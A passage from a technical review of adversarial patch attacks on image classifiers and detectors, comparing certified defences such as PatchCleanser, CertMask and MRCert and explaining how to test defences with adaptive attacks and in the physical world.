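windows, so it touches at most 6 × 6 = 36 in total. If all 36 switch from the correct class to the same rival, the correct class loses 36 votes and the rival gains 36. A lead of more than 72 votes is therefore safe wherever the patch is. The image has 26 × 26 = 676 windows, so in a contest between two classes the winner needs at least 375 votes.

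Clipped BagNet (2020) adds up evidence scores instead of votes, but clips each score so that no window can contribute more than a fixed amount. Setting the evidence to zero in every window the patch can reach and adding up the rest gives the lowest score the correct class can have under attack. *PatchGuard* (2020) also uses small receptive fields, but it tries to detect and remove the corrupted features before adding up the evidence.

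A 17-pixel window shows very little of an object, which lowers accuracy even when there is no attack. On unattacked ImageNet photographs, Clipped BagNet was only 49.5% accurate and the BagNet version of PatchGuard 54.6%. Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so the small windows limit it too.

### Two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser puts its masks on the image, so it works with any classifier. Its masks must be placed so that at least one of them completely covers the patch, wherever the patch is. For an image $n$ pixels wide, a patch up to $p$ pixels wide and $k$ masks along each axis, Xiang and colleagues set the distance $s$ between masks and the mask width $m$ as follows:

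$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n-p+1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1$$

With $n = 224$, $p = 32$ and $k = 6$, the distance is 33 pixels and each mask is 64 pixels wide. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last moved back to fit inside the image. A patch that starts at any pixel from 0 to 32 lies completely under the first mask, and one that starts at 33 lies under the second. Using the same positions vertically gives 36 masks. The patch covers about 2% of the image and each mask about 8%.

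To classify an image, the program follows these steps:

1. It applies each of the 36 masks separately and classifies the 36 masked images. If they all get the same label, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it finds the most common label and looks at each mask that gave a different one. It keeps that mask in place, adds each of the 36 masks in turn, and returns the mask's label if all the results agree with it.
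3. If no label passes this test, it returns the most common label from the first step.

Suppose that a sticker on a stop sign makes the classifier label 35 of the masked images "speed limit", and only the image whose mask covers the whole sticker is labelled "stop sign". A majority vote would be wrong, but PatchCleanser checks the one image with a different label by adding a second mask. The first mask already hides the sticker, so the second only hides a bit more of an ordinary stop sign, and the label stays "stop sign".

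This is certain to work if the classifier gives the correct label on the unattacked image under every single mask and every pair of masks. With 36 masks, there are $36 \times 35 / 2 = 630$ pairs, so a program has to check 630 + 36 = 666 predictions. If all of them are correct, PatchCleanser cannot return a wrong label for any patch in the threat model. Let $m^*$ be a mask that covers the patch. The masked image is then the same whether or not there was a patch, which rules out a wrong answer at each step:

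- In step 1, a wrong label would need all 36 predictions to be wrong, but the prediction with $m^*$ is correct.
- In step 2, a wrong label would have to survive every added mask. One of the added masks is $m^*$, which removes the patch and gives the correct label.
- In step 3, if the most common label were wrong, $m^*$ would be among the dissenting masks. Its label would have passed step 2, so the program would already have returned the correct answer.

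The proof never uses the content of the patch, so it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Accuracy and cost

The table gives results on ImageNet for a square patch covering 2% of the image. The time is for one image on one graphics card.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ViT-B/16) | 84.8% | – | 17 ms |
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% | 12 ms |
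| PatchGuard with BagNet | 54.6% | 26.0% | 44 ms |
| PatchCleanser with ResNet-50, 36 masks | 81.6% | 53.0% | 570 ms |
| PatchCleanser with ViT-B/16, 36 masks | 83.9% | 62.1% | 672 ms |
| PatchCleanser with ViT-B/16, 4 masks | 82.7% | 44.3% | 79 ms |

With ViT and 36 masks, PatchCleanser lost less than 1 point of clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy was higher than the clean accuracy of either BagNet defence, but it took about 40 times as long as the undefended network. Using four masks is much faster, but each mask then has to be 128 pixels wide and hides a third of the image.

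Certification rates also vary widely between classes, which the average doesn't show. Xiang and colleagues certified every test image of some classes, such as hamsters, but only 4% of the images labelled "screen". Small objects generally did worse, since a mask can hide them completely.

Xiang and colleagues also compared the certificate with an ordinary attack on 1,000 photographs. When the attacker took 100 optimisation steps at one patch position, PatchCleanser's accuracy was 77.2%. With 200 steps at ten positions, it fell to 69.9%. A better attack might lower accuracy further, but not below the 63.6% certified for those photographs.

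The proof requires correct answers on masked images, so training for accidental occlusion helps. Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned their networks with Cutout, using two blank squares 128 pixels wide. This raised ResNet's certified accuracy from 41.6% to 53.0% on ImageNet and from 39.4% to 78.8% on CIFAR-10. ViT, which already tolerated masks better, rose only from 59.4% to 62.1% on ImageNet. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) develops this idea with Greedy Cutout, another occlusion-based training method.

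The worst-case running time is easier to reduce than the typical one. On clean images the masks usually agree, so PatchCleanser often needs only 36 predictions, but an attacker can force it to run many second-round tests. Xiang and colleagues describe an alternative called challenger masking, which takes two masks that give different labels, applies both together and discards one according to the result. Each comparison removes one mask, so 36 masks need at most 36 + 35 = 71 predictions. A mask that covers the patch is never discarded on an image that passes the 666 checks, so certified accuracy stays the same, but clean accuracy is slightly lower. *PatchCURE* (2023) describes a way to trade robustness for speed by applying the two rounds to a feature map inside the network, so that the early layers run only once.

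### When a mask hides the deciding detail

Many objects remain recognisable with 8% or 16% of the image covered, but some classes differ only in a small detail that a mask can hide. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to 43 types of German road sign, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With ordinary training, certified accuracy was 1.7% for a small convolutional network and 4.8% for ResNet-50. Any of the four central masks could hide the number on a speed-limit sign, and with one of them in place the small network misclassified 50–59% of the images. PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test when it used this network.

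Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on images covered by random pairs of the defence's masks, choosing central masks more often. The defence stayed the same, so the proof still applied.

| ResNet-50 on 2,000 test images | Ordinary training | Training on mask pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy with PatchCleanser | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Certified accuracy | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy under attack without PatchCleanser | 76.6% | 80.7% |
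| Accuracy under attack with PatchCleanser | 74.6% | 85.7% |

With ordinary training, adding PatchCleanser slightly lowered accuracy under attack because the network made many mistakes on masked signs. The attack was non-adaptive, so only the certified figures apply to an attacker who knows the defence. Each network was trained once, and all the patches were digital.

When the number was covered, the network may have learned to use parts of the digits that were still visible, or scenery that tends to appear near particular signs. Saxena and colleagues did not test this. A certificate for that photograph would be valid either way, but if the network relied on scenery, certified accuracy could be lower on roads with different surroundings.

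### CertMask and its decision rule

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) claim in *CertMask* that one round of masking is enough. They place the masks closer together so that every possible patch position lies completely inside at least $k$ masks, with $k = 6$ in their main experiments. They report 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet for a 2% patch, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser.

CertMask returns a label if the classifier gives that label to every masked image. If the labels differ and one class appears exactly $k$ times, it returns that class. The idea is that a patch fools the classifier in every masked image where it is visible, so only the $k$ images with the patch covered get the correct label. In all other cases, CertMask returns the most common class.

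An attacker does not have to cooperate with this assumption. For a 32-pixel patch, the published formula with 48-pixel masks gives

$$\left\lceil \frac{3 \times 224}{48-32} \right\rceil \times \left\lceil \frac{2 \times 224}{48-32} \right\rceil = 42 \times 28 = 1{,}176$$

masks. Suppose that all 1,176 masked versions of an unattacked photograph give "stop sign". The attacker then adds a sticker that changes exactly six of them to "speed limit", perhaps because it only works when a mask also hides an important part of the sign. "Speed limit" now appears exactly $k$ times, so CertMask returns it, although 1,170 predictions are still correct.

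A strong sticker can also defeat the rule if it fails to fool the classifier under one extra mask. If six masks cover the sticker and a seventh hides enough of it to restore the right answer, "stop sign" appears seven times. No class appears exactly six times, so CertMask returns the most common class, "speed limit".

No rule that uses only these 1,176 labels would solve the problem. Six labels for one class and 1,170 for another could come from a photograph of the first class with a very effective patch, or from a photograph of the second class with a patch that changed six predictions. The positions of the six masks may not distinguish these cases, because the attacker could try to cause errors under six masks that all cover some other possible patch position. PatchCleanser's second round distinguishes them because adding a mask that covers the real patch changes a false dissenting label,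 which the program then rejects.

Lyu and colleagues prove four theorems, all about how many masks cover a patch. They do not prove, in the paper or its supplement, that the decision rule returns the correct label, or explain how they calculated the certified accuracies. The reported accuracy for a 3% patch is highest, at 78.6%, when $k = 1$, although a single changed prediction could then determine the label returned. Certified accuracy also falls to about 62% with masks 120 pixels wide, which is difficult to reconcile with the figure of about 66.8% for patches 130 pixels wide, since those need even larger masks.

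These counterexamples do not show how easily an attacker could find such a patch for a real network, and Lyu and colleagues report no attack on CertMask. But a certificate has to rule out every patch, so the 75.5% should not count as certified accuracy without a proof of the rule. The claimed saving in computation is also doubtful. CertMask's computation grows linearly with the number of masks and PatchCleanser's worst case grows quadratically, but in these settings CertMask uses 1,176 masks, more than the 666 predictions PatchCleanser needs for a full certification.

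### Detecting an attack instead of recovering the label

PatchCleanser provides certified recovery, meaning the system still returns the correct label under attack. Certified detection is a weaker guarantee that the system will either return the correct label or raise an alarm. One round of masking is enough to provide it.

A detection system can raise an alarm whenever the masked predictions disagree. If the classifier is correct under every mask on the unattacked image, it will still give the correct label after an attack when the mask covers the patch. The attacker therefore can't make all the predictions agree on a wrong label. The system doesn't need a second round of masking because it doesn't have to decide which prediction to trust.

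Xiang and colleagues tested Minority Reports, an earlier detection defence, with the same masks as PatchCleanser. The defence reached up to 74.3% certified accuracy on ImageNet. When they adjusted it to roughly match PatchCleanser's clean accuracy of around 84%, its certified accuracy was also similar, at about 60%.

An attacker can make a detection system raise an alarm every time. This might be acceptable at a guarded entrance, where someone could check, but a driverless car with nobody to take over would still need to read the road sign.

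### Certifying an image while the system is in use

PatchCleanser may recover the correct label from an attacked image but be unable to certify that it has. The certification check needs the correct label, which is unknown when the system is in use. If a program substitutes the network's own answer on the incoming image, the check will fail whenever a patch has changed that answer, because the mask that covers the patch will restore the original answer.

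*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) solves this by using up to four masks at a time. If the network's answer stays the same under every pair of masks, the program returns it. Otherwise, it looks for one mask under which the answer stays the same when any two more masks are added, and returns that answer. To certify this answer, it checks that adding any three more masks doesn't change it. The extra checks are necessary because the proof has to allow for another patch besides the one already there.

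If every combination of four masks gives the correct label on the unattacked image, the program will recover and certify that label for any single patch. Zhou and colleagues call this round-trip certification. The table compares the method with PatchCURE on ImageNet.

| Patch width | Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Round-trip certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | Impossible |
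| 16 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | Impossible |
| 32 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 photographs with patches. Of the photographs where the patch fooled the undefended network, MRCert certified the correct label for 35.1% with 16-pixel patches and 24.8% with 32-pixel patches. PatchCURE certified the correct label for none of them. Certifying all of ImageNet's validation images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

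A certificate that MRCert issues in use guarantees that the label is the one the system would have given to the same image without the patch, as long as the image contains no more than one patch within the size limit. The label can still be wrong, because MRCert can certify a mistake that the classifier would also have made on the unpatched sign.

### ObjectSeeker for detectors

A detector has to find an unknown number of objects, so its outputs on the masked images can't be checked for agreement on a single label. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) describes a certified defence against hiding attacks. The defence draws vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it runs an ordinary detector twice, blanking out a different side each time. If a patch lies entirely on one side of a line, one of these two images contains none of it.

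ObjectSeeker then combines the boxes from all the masked images and removes duplicates. This step also has to be secure, since an attacker might otherwise use a false box to make the program discard a real one. A separate procedure certifies individual objects, rather than whole images, by checking whether the defence is guaranteed to detect each object for every patch position in the threat model.

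If a pedestrian has a patch on their chest, blanking everything above a horizontal line just below the patch leaves their legs visible. Blanking along other lines may leave the head or one side of the body, depending on where the patch is. The certificate requires the detector to recognise the pedestrian from at least one patch-free part of the image for every possible patch position, so a pedestrian who is small or already half hidden by a car will be harder to certify.

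ObjectSeeker blanks a whole side of the image, so one fixed set of its masks can remove patches of many shapes and sizes, unlike PatchCleanser's square masks. Its guarantee does not cover appearing attacks, and in Zheng and colleagues' tests it was much less accurate against a known attack than the best uncertified defence.

### Patches that do not match the assumptions

PatchCleanser's guarantee covers only patches up to the largest size the engineers allowed for. In the example with 32-pixel patches, the masks are 64 pixels wide, but they do not cover every 33-pixel patch. A patch that occupies pixels 32 to 64 extends past the first mask, which ends at pixel 63, and begins before the next, which starts at pixel 33. The defence may still return the correct answer, but the proof no longer applies. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends PatchCleanser to classifiers that name several objects in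 an image, also needs an upper estimate of the patch size.

Overestimating the patch size is safer than underestimating it. Xiang and colleagues set the masks for patches with up to four times the true area and found that clean accuracy hardly changed, while certified accuracy fell gradually. Allowing for larger patches still lowers certified accuracy, which on ImageNet was 46.1% for patches 64 pixels wide and 20.5% for patches half as wide as the image.

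The masks must also suit the shape of the patch. A strip 5 pixels high and 100 pixels wide has about the same area as a square patch covering 1% of the image, but the masks for that square are only 55 pixels wide, too narrow to cover the strip. To cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image, Xiang and colleagues used masks designed for six different shapes. On 500 ImageNet photographs, certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for square patches alone.

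To allow for two patches, the program has to use pairs of masks where it previously used single ones. Certification then requires correct answers under every combination of up to four masks. With a 6 × 6 grid, that is

$$36 + 630 + 7{,}140 + 58{,}905 = 66{,}711$$

predictions for each image, about 100 times as many as for one patch. Certified accuracy against two 1% patches was 45.8%, compared with 63.2% for a single patch of 2%, so splitting the same area in two helps the attacker considerably. Zhou and colleagues found that PatchCURE could not certify a single image against two patches 48 pixels wide or larger.

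If a patch is larger than the masks, every masked image still contains part of it. A strong enough patch could then cause the same wrong prediction on every masked image. PatchCleanser would return that label after the first round, and a detection system that relies on disagreement among predictions would raise no alarm.

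## Testing a defence with attacks adapted to it

Most defences have no certificate, so their designers can only attack them and report how much accuracy remains. If the attack is weak, the defence looks more robust than it is.

### What fell in 2020

In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) re-examined two early defences, Hayes's inpainting defence (known as watermarking) and *Local Gradients Smoothing* (LGS). They optimised patches against an ImageNet classifier, with and without accounting for the defence. Accounting for the defence reduced accuracy from more than 70% to less than 15% for LGS, and from about 50% to less than 15% for watermarking.

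In the same year, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues published *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They attacked 13 recent defences, designed mainly for faint noise rather than patches, and got past all of them, in most cases reducing accuracy to near zero. The defences' designers had already tried adaptive attacks, so a test described as adaptive is not necessarily a strong one.

LGS more than doubled detectors' average AP in Zheng and colleagues' non-adaptive tests. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) adapted AdvPatch, a square patch that hides people from detectors, to LGS by computing gradients through the smoothing. Faster R-CNN's AP@0.5 under attack was lower with LGS (24.76%) than without a defence (36.99%).

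### The steps of an evaluation

To judge a reported test, a reader can check whether the testers took these steps:

1. State the threat model, including the size of the patch and what the attacker knows. The attacker should normally know the defence and all its parameters.
2. Optimise the patch against the defence and the model together, and score their final output.
3. If part of the defence gives no useful gradient, use a smooth approximation of that part when computing gradients.
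4. If the defence uses random numbers, average the gradient over many draws.
5. Repeat the attack with patches of different sizes and at different positions.
6. Try several objectives, since the most effective one differs between defences.
7. Check that more attack effort never helps the defender.

The last step can reveal mistakes in the others. An attacker with more optimisation steps, more random starts or more knowledge can always use the weaker attack, so the defended model's accuracy should fall or stay the same. If it rises, the stronger attack has failed to find patches that the weaker one found. The tester should then improve the search and, in the meantime, report the lowest accuracy from any attack. Larger patches should also do more harm, and a patch that covers the whole object should almost always succeed.

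### Gradient masking

Most attacks improve a patch by following the gradient of the loss. A defence can make this gradient zero, misleading or very noisy while leaving the model just as vulnerable to the right patch. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Suppose a defence gives each region a suspicion score and blackens the region if the score is above 0.5. If a small change to the patch lowers its score from 0.70 to 0.69, the region is still blackened, so the model's output stays the same and the gradient is zero. A gradient-based search then stops, even though a patch with a score of 0.49 would not be blackened.

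If $g$ is the defence's processing step, $f$ the model and $L$ the loss, the gradient for an image $x$ with label $y$ is

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)),y) = J_g(x)^\top\, \nabla_z L(f(z),y), \qquad z = g(x)$$

The matrix $J_g$ describes how the processed image responds to small changes in the original. In the example it is zero for the blackened region. The attacker therefore runs the real defence to compute $z$ but replaces $J_g$ with the matrix of a similar, smooth function. The simplest replacement is the identity matrix, which treats the defence as if it left the image unchanged. The attacker must still measure success on the real defence.

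The identity is a reasonable approximation for image compression, which changes each pixel only a little. It is much less suitable for a defence that erases the patch, because it doesn't account for how the patch could avoid being erased. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless used this approximation against SAC, which erases patches. Faster R-CNN with SAC still had an AP of 57.72% under AdvPatch, well above the 36.99% without a defence. Zheng and colleagues had found SAC easy to bypass, so the attack was probably too weak. Zhang and colleagues targeted NAPGuard more directly, by adding a term that lowers the response of its patch detector.

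Random defences need a further step. If $r_1, \dots, r_K$ are separate draws of the defence's random numbers, the attacker uses

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L(f(g(x,r_k)),y)$$

An attack on a randomised defence can use expectation over transformation by averaging the gradient over the defence's random draws instead of over camera positions. Averaging 100 independent draws reduces the standard deviation of the noise in the gradient tenfold.

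In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) tried to make averaging less useful by putting small learned filters in front of a classifier and training them so that their gradients point in different directions. The defence is meant for faint noise. They argue that a perturbation made for one filter will then rarely work on another, but an attacker who averages over the filters can do better. If four gradients have equal length and are at right angles to each other, their average has a cosine of 0.5 with each, so a small step along it raises all four losses at half the rate of a step tailored to one filter. Differing gradients can slow an attack, but they do not rule out a perturbation that works on every filter.

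### The infrared study

Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, illustrate why testers need to optimise the patch again after adding a defence. They adapted CLIP to infrared images and designed a patch of curved lines for a person's clothing. An attack succeeded if the model gave the person any other label, such as "zebra". They used only images in which the model had recognised a person, so its ordinary mistakes did not inflate the success rate.

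To defend the model, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned it on images with the patch at different angles, sizes and degrees of distortion. They also tested Hayes's watermarking defence, with and without information about the patch's location.

| Defence | Patch | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 94.33% |
| Watermarking, patch location unknown | Original | 45.33% |
| Watermarking, patch location known | Original | 24.67% |
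| Training on the patch | Original | 15.33% |
| Training on the patch | Re-optimised | 78.00% |

Training on the patch seemed to lower the attack's success rate by 79 points, but the reduction was only 16 points once the attacker optimised a new patch, because the model had mostly learned to resist one pattern. Hu and colleagues did not report results against a re-optimised patch for the watermarking defence, so its figures are comparable with the 15.33% but not with the 78.00%. Given what Chiang and colleagues found, those figures probably overstate the defence's protection too.

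The attacker in this study had no gradients, but could see the features the model computed from each image and used these to score candidate patches. The search used 50 candidates and 100 generations of a form of differential evolution, the method Lu used to choose which pixels to cover. This was feasible because fewer than 100 numbers describe the curved lines. A patch with thousands of free pixels would be much harder to optimise this way.

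### Does a difficult gradient make a defence robust?

According to Zheng and colleagues, PAD resists adaptive attacks because it is difficult to compute useful gradients through its segmentation model, and DIFFender resists them because of random noise.

Both obstacles do slow an attack. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, so running it once on the 614 training images of INRIA-Person, a dataset that attackers often use to make patches, takes about five hours. A hundred passes would take three weeks on one machine, which might deter a casual attacker.

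A better attack may get past a defence that makes gradients hard to use, even if the defence is unchanged. PAD's segmentation model is a neural network, so it has gradients, and an attacker can approximate the thresholds around it. The attacker could also try to lower the scores PAD uses to choose suspicious regions, which would not require a gradient through the segmentation model. Against DIFFender, the attacker can average over the noise. Guesmi and Shafique similarly point out that diffusion models that clean up faint noise remain vulnerable if the attacker includes the cleaning step in the optimisation. Even if gradients remain unusable, a search without them can succeed when the patch has few adjustable numbers, as the infrared study shows.

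PAD and DIFFender may still withstand adapted attacks, because a patch that looks natural enough to escape them may be too weak to fool the detector. A test in which the attacker had no useful gradient cannot establish this. Much stronger evidence would be the failure of attacks that use a good approximation of the gradient, of attacks that use a gradient-free search, and of patches made for similar defences.

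### When hiding a patch weakens it

Attackers often add a stealth term to the loss, which rewards patches that the defence does not notice. Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DISPATCH*, used one to test their own defence, DisPatch. The defence works as follows:

1. It divides the image into a checkerboard of 32 × 32 cells. A diffusion model redraws half of the cells from the other half, then does the reverse, which produces a complete new version of the image.
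2. It measures how much each pixel has changed and divides the pixels into two groups, those with large changes and those with small ones.
3. It uses the redrawn version of the pixels with large changes and keeps the original version of the rest.

Because the diffusion model learned from ordinary photographs, it tends to change a patch more than its surroundings. Ma and colleagues therefore optimised patches with the loss

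$$L = L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha L_{\text{stealth}}$$

where $L_{\text{stealth}}$ is the average change in the patch's pixels when the model redraws them. The table gives the mean average precision (mAP), at an overlap threshold of 0.5, of YOLOv3 detecting people under AdvPatch. On unattacked images it was 0.910 without a defence.

| Weight of the stealth term, $\alpha$ | No defence | DisPatch |
|---|---|---|
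| 0 (non-adaptive) | 0.498 | 0.903 |
| 0.5 | 0.761 | 0.908 |
| 1 | 0.802 | 0.908 |
| 5 | 0.857 | 0.904 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that DisPatch is robust to adaptive attacks, but the stealth term weakened the patch even against the undefended detector. The patch lowered that detector's score by 0.412 without the term and by only 0.149 with $\alpha = 0.5$. The high scores in the last column are therefore weak evidence of the defence's robustness. The attack also fails the last check in the list of steps, because knowing about DisPatch did not help the attacker at any weight.

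Ma and colleagues suggest that the patches were weak because the gradients of the two terms pointed in largely opposite directions during optimisation. Neither loss had settled after 5,000 iterations. Perhaps no patch can both fool YOLOv3 and survive redrawing. However, 0.5 was the smallest non-zero weight they tried, and a smaller one might have left the patch stronger. The stealth term is also stricter than the attacker needs, because a patch can change when the model redraws it as long as the detector still misses the person afterwards.

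A more direct attack would optimise the patch against the final detections, through the whole of DisPatch, and average over the diffusion model's random draws. This may be practical, because DisPatch uses only five sampling steps by default. Ma and colleagues varied the patch's size, apparently only with the non-adaptive attack. When they increased its height from 20% to 30% of the diagonal of the person's bounding box, the undefended detector's mAP fell below 0.10, while DisPatch kept mAP above 0.60.

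*SpaNN* describes the same trade-off for a defence that raises an alarm and leaves the image unchanged. Its adaptive attack weights the alarm score by $\gamma$ and the original attack loss by $1-\gamma$. The researchers tried six non-zero values of $\gamma$, from 0.0001 to 0.95, and made five patches for each. As $\gamma$ increased, putting more weight on avoiding the alarm, the patches' effectiveness against the undefended detector fell faster than SpaNN's detection rate. The researchers take this as evidence that SpaNN is robust.

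The argument is stronger here than for DisPatch. SpaNN passes the image on unaltered, so the undefended detector's errors are the ones that matter, and the much smaller weights give the attacker a better chance of finding a compromise. But two separate rates are not enough to tell how often a patch both fools the detector and avoids the alarm. If a patch worked on 40% of images and SpaNN detected it on 80%, the attacker's success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. The test should report that combined rate directly.

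The attack on SpaNN may also have been weaker than it could have been. The alarm score is computed after hard thresholds and a clustering step, so the result depends on how well the attacker approximates the gradients of those steps. With a fixed weight on the alarm score, the optimisation also keeps lowering the score after it is low enough to avoid an alarm, instead of concentrating on fooling the detector.

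The patches made for SpaNN also evaded Jedi and Themis (which looks for dense groups of strong activations) more often than the adaptive attacks reported in the original Jedi and Themis papers. Some of these missed alarms may be harmless, because in this test both defences raised an alarm only if covering a suspicious region changed the model's answer, and covering a patch that no longer fools the model may not change it.

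### Adversarial Spectrum Defense

Zhang and colleagues designed their own defence, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), with adaptive attacks in mind. It blurs regions that contain strong patterns and relies on an adversarially trained detector to withstand weak ones.

ASD finds the patterns with a wavelet transform, which separates an image into details of different sizes. It converts the image to greyscale, with brightness between 0 and 1, and divides it into blocks of 2 × 2 pixels. If the top row of a block is $a, b$ and the bottom row is $c, d$, the program computes

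$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}(b+d-a-c), \quad v = \tfrac{1}{2}(c+d-a-b), \quad e = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+d-b-c)$$

The strength of the detail is $D = \sqrt{h^2+v^2+e^2}$. $D$ is 0.8 for a block with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which might belong to a patch, and about 0.05 for a gently shaded block with rows (0.50, 0.55) and (0.52, 0.57). ASD averages the strengths over neighbouring blocks and marks any area where the average exceeds 0.17. It repeats this on coarser versions of the image to find larger patterns, then blurs every marked area.

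Looking for large patterns is risky because a small person can resemble one. ASD therefore runs the detector on four versions of the image, which use zero to three levels of detail, and merges the detected boxes. The detector is an existing Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained on faint noise of up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels.

Zhang and colleagues designed three adaptive attacks. The table gives AP@0.5 under AdvPatch.

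| Attack | ASD with an ordinary detector | ASD with the adversarially trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient through the whole pipeline | 71.68% | 90.04% |
| Loss term that penalises strong detail | 71.85% | 88.00% |
| Patch limited to a narrow range of brightness | 58.78% | 92.71% |

The most effective attack depended on the detector, so testers need several objectives. The first column also shows how far a search can fall short of the worst case. The first attack could use any pattern, including every low-contrast one available to the third, so a perfect search would have reduced AP to 58.78% or less, but the actual search left it nearly 13 points higher. The 88.00% in the second column is also only an upper limit on the worst-case AP.

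The third attack used the known threshold. If all the patch's pixels have brightness between 0.415 and 0.585, no block inside it can have $D$ above 0.17, and the same holds at the coarser levels. Zhang and colleagues prove that a small change to the pixels produces weak detail. But they also argue the converse, that any patch with detail weak enough to avoid the mask must be a small change, which the adversarially trained detector can handle. A plain grey square on a white shirt is a counterexample, because it changes the pixels a lot but has no detail inside it. Such a patch could therefore get past both parts of the defence, and only experiments can show how serious this weakness is.

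The next table gives the main results with adaptive attacks on each defence, all using the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN. AdvTshirt is a larger patch on a shirt, and AdvTexture and AdvCaT are the clothing textures used to test PBCAT.

| Added defence | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt | AdvTexture | AdvCaT | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.46% | 9.59% | 29.08% | 39.59% | 33.43% |
| LGS | 63.27% | 35.41% | 44.63% | 44.10% | 46.85% |
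| NAPGuard | 82.13% | 36.84% | 27.57% | 41.31% | 46.96% |
| ASD | 88.00% | 62.04% | 70.08% | 54.64% | 68.69% |

The claimed gain of 21.73 points is the difference between the means for ASD and NAPGuard, the best earlier defence in the comparison. It falls to 14.47 points when the means include two attacks with faint noise, which the trained detector already resists. For YOLOv8, Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 10.15 points over adversarial training alone. The gain over LGS, the best earlier defence on that detector, was 4.67 points (57.81% for ASD and 53.14% for LGS).

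The comparison also leaves out PBCAT, which Li and colleagues tested on Faster R-CNN with a patch attack and both clothing textures. The undefended scores in the two papers differ by less than half a point, so a rough comparison is reasonable. ASD is about 10 points ahead of PBCAT under both the patch attack and AdvTexture but 2 points behind under AdvCaT, for an average lead of about 6 points.

ASD has little effect on the detection of people in unattacked photographs, where AP was 96.12% with it and 95.96% without. But across all the object classes in COCO, mAP averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 fell from 0.374 to 0.349. ASD also increases the time to process an image from 23 to 57 milliseconds.

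The researchers who designed ASD also designed the attacks on it and produced all these results. They do not report how AP changes with more optimisation steps or random starts, so readers cannot tell whether more of either would have strengthened the attacks. The code is public, so others could attack ASD independently. A good first test would be low-contrast patches that differ strongly from the clothing around them, because neither the mask nor the training on faint noise clearly protects against them.

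## Testing defences in the physical world

Most of the attacks described so far changed pixels in an image file. An attacker in the physical world has to print a pattern and attach it to an object, and the pattern must still work when a camera records it. These extra steps often weaken an attack, but a digital test can also understate the danger.

### Between the printer and the model

A printer can reproduce only some of the colours a screen can show, but this limit doesn't always weaken an adversarial patch. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to measure their printer's range. They then optimised patches for vehicle roofs using only printable colours, and compared them with patches that used a standard digital palette. Using printable colours strengthened the attack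 on three of six ordinary segmentation models, but weakened it on a seventh, which takes its class names as text, and on two of four detectors.

Distance removes fine detail. If a pattern has $R$ elements across a side of $s$ metres, and each image pixel covers $g$ metres of the scene, the number of elements per pixel along one side is

$$\rho = \frac{Rg}{s}$$

With 256 elements across 2 metres and pixels that cover 5.6 centimetres, each pixel is $\rho = 7.2$ elements wide and averages about 51 elements. In simulated images taken from almost directly overhead, the attack succeeded on 69.1% of vehicles at 19–30 metres and 3.6% at 50–63 metres.

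An oblique view makes the pattern look narrower, halving its apparent width at 60 degrees. In the same simulations, the attack success rate fell from 28.9% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. The time of day mattered less, with success rates between 10.8% and 17.4%. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 1.4 centimetres during a 10-millisecond exposure, which is enough to blur narrow stripes, and their clothing also folds as they walk.

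Shrestha and colleagues' printed decals had no detectable effect, but this result doesn't contradict their simulation, which found a 12.1% success rate. The physical test was so small that the true rate could have been as high as 13.3%.

### How pasted patches mislead

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measured the error of digital tests directly. They attached printed patches to seven objects, including a stop sign and a laptop, and took about 305 photographs of each scene. They then made two digital versions from the same camera positions. For one, they warped the patch to match the view and pasted it onto an image of the scene. For the other, they built the patch into a 3D reconstruction made with Gaussian splatting. The table shows how often a vision transformer gave the label the attacker wanted.

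| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | Pasted patch | Patch in 3D reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| All photographs | All angles | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

Pasting greatly overstated the danger at close range and steep angles, and understated it in the three frontal views. These errors partly cancel out, so the overall averages differ by only 6 points. The 3D reconstruction was much more accurate up to 3 metres but overstated the danger beyond that, so its almost perfect average is also misleading.

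### What a physical test should report

A useful report of a physical test includes:

- the printed size, the share of the object it covers, the printer and the material;
- results for each distance, angle and light level, with the object both still and moving;
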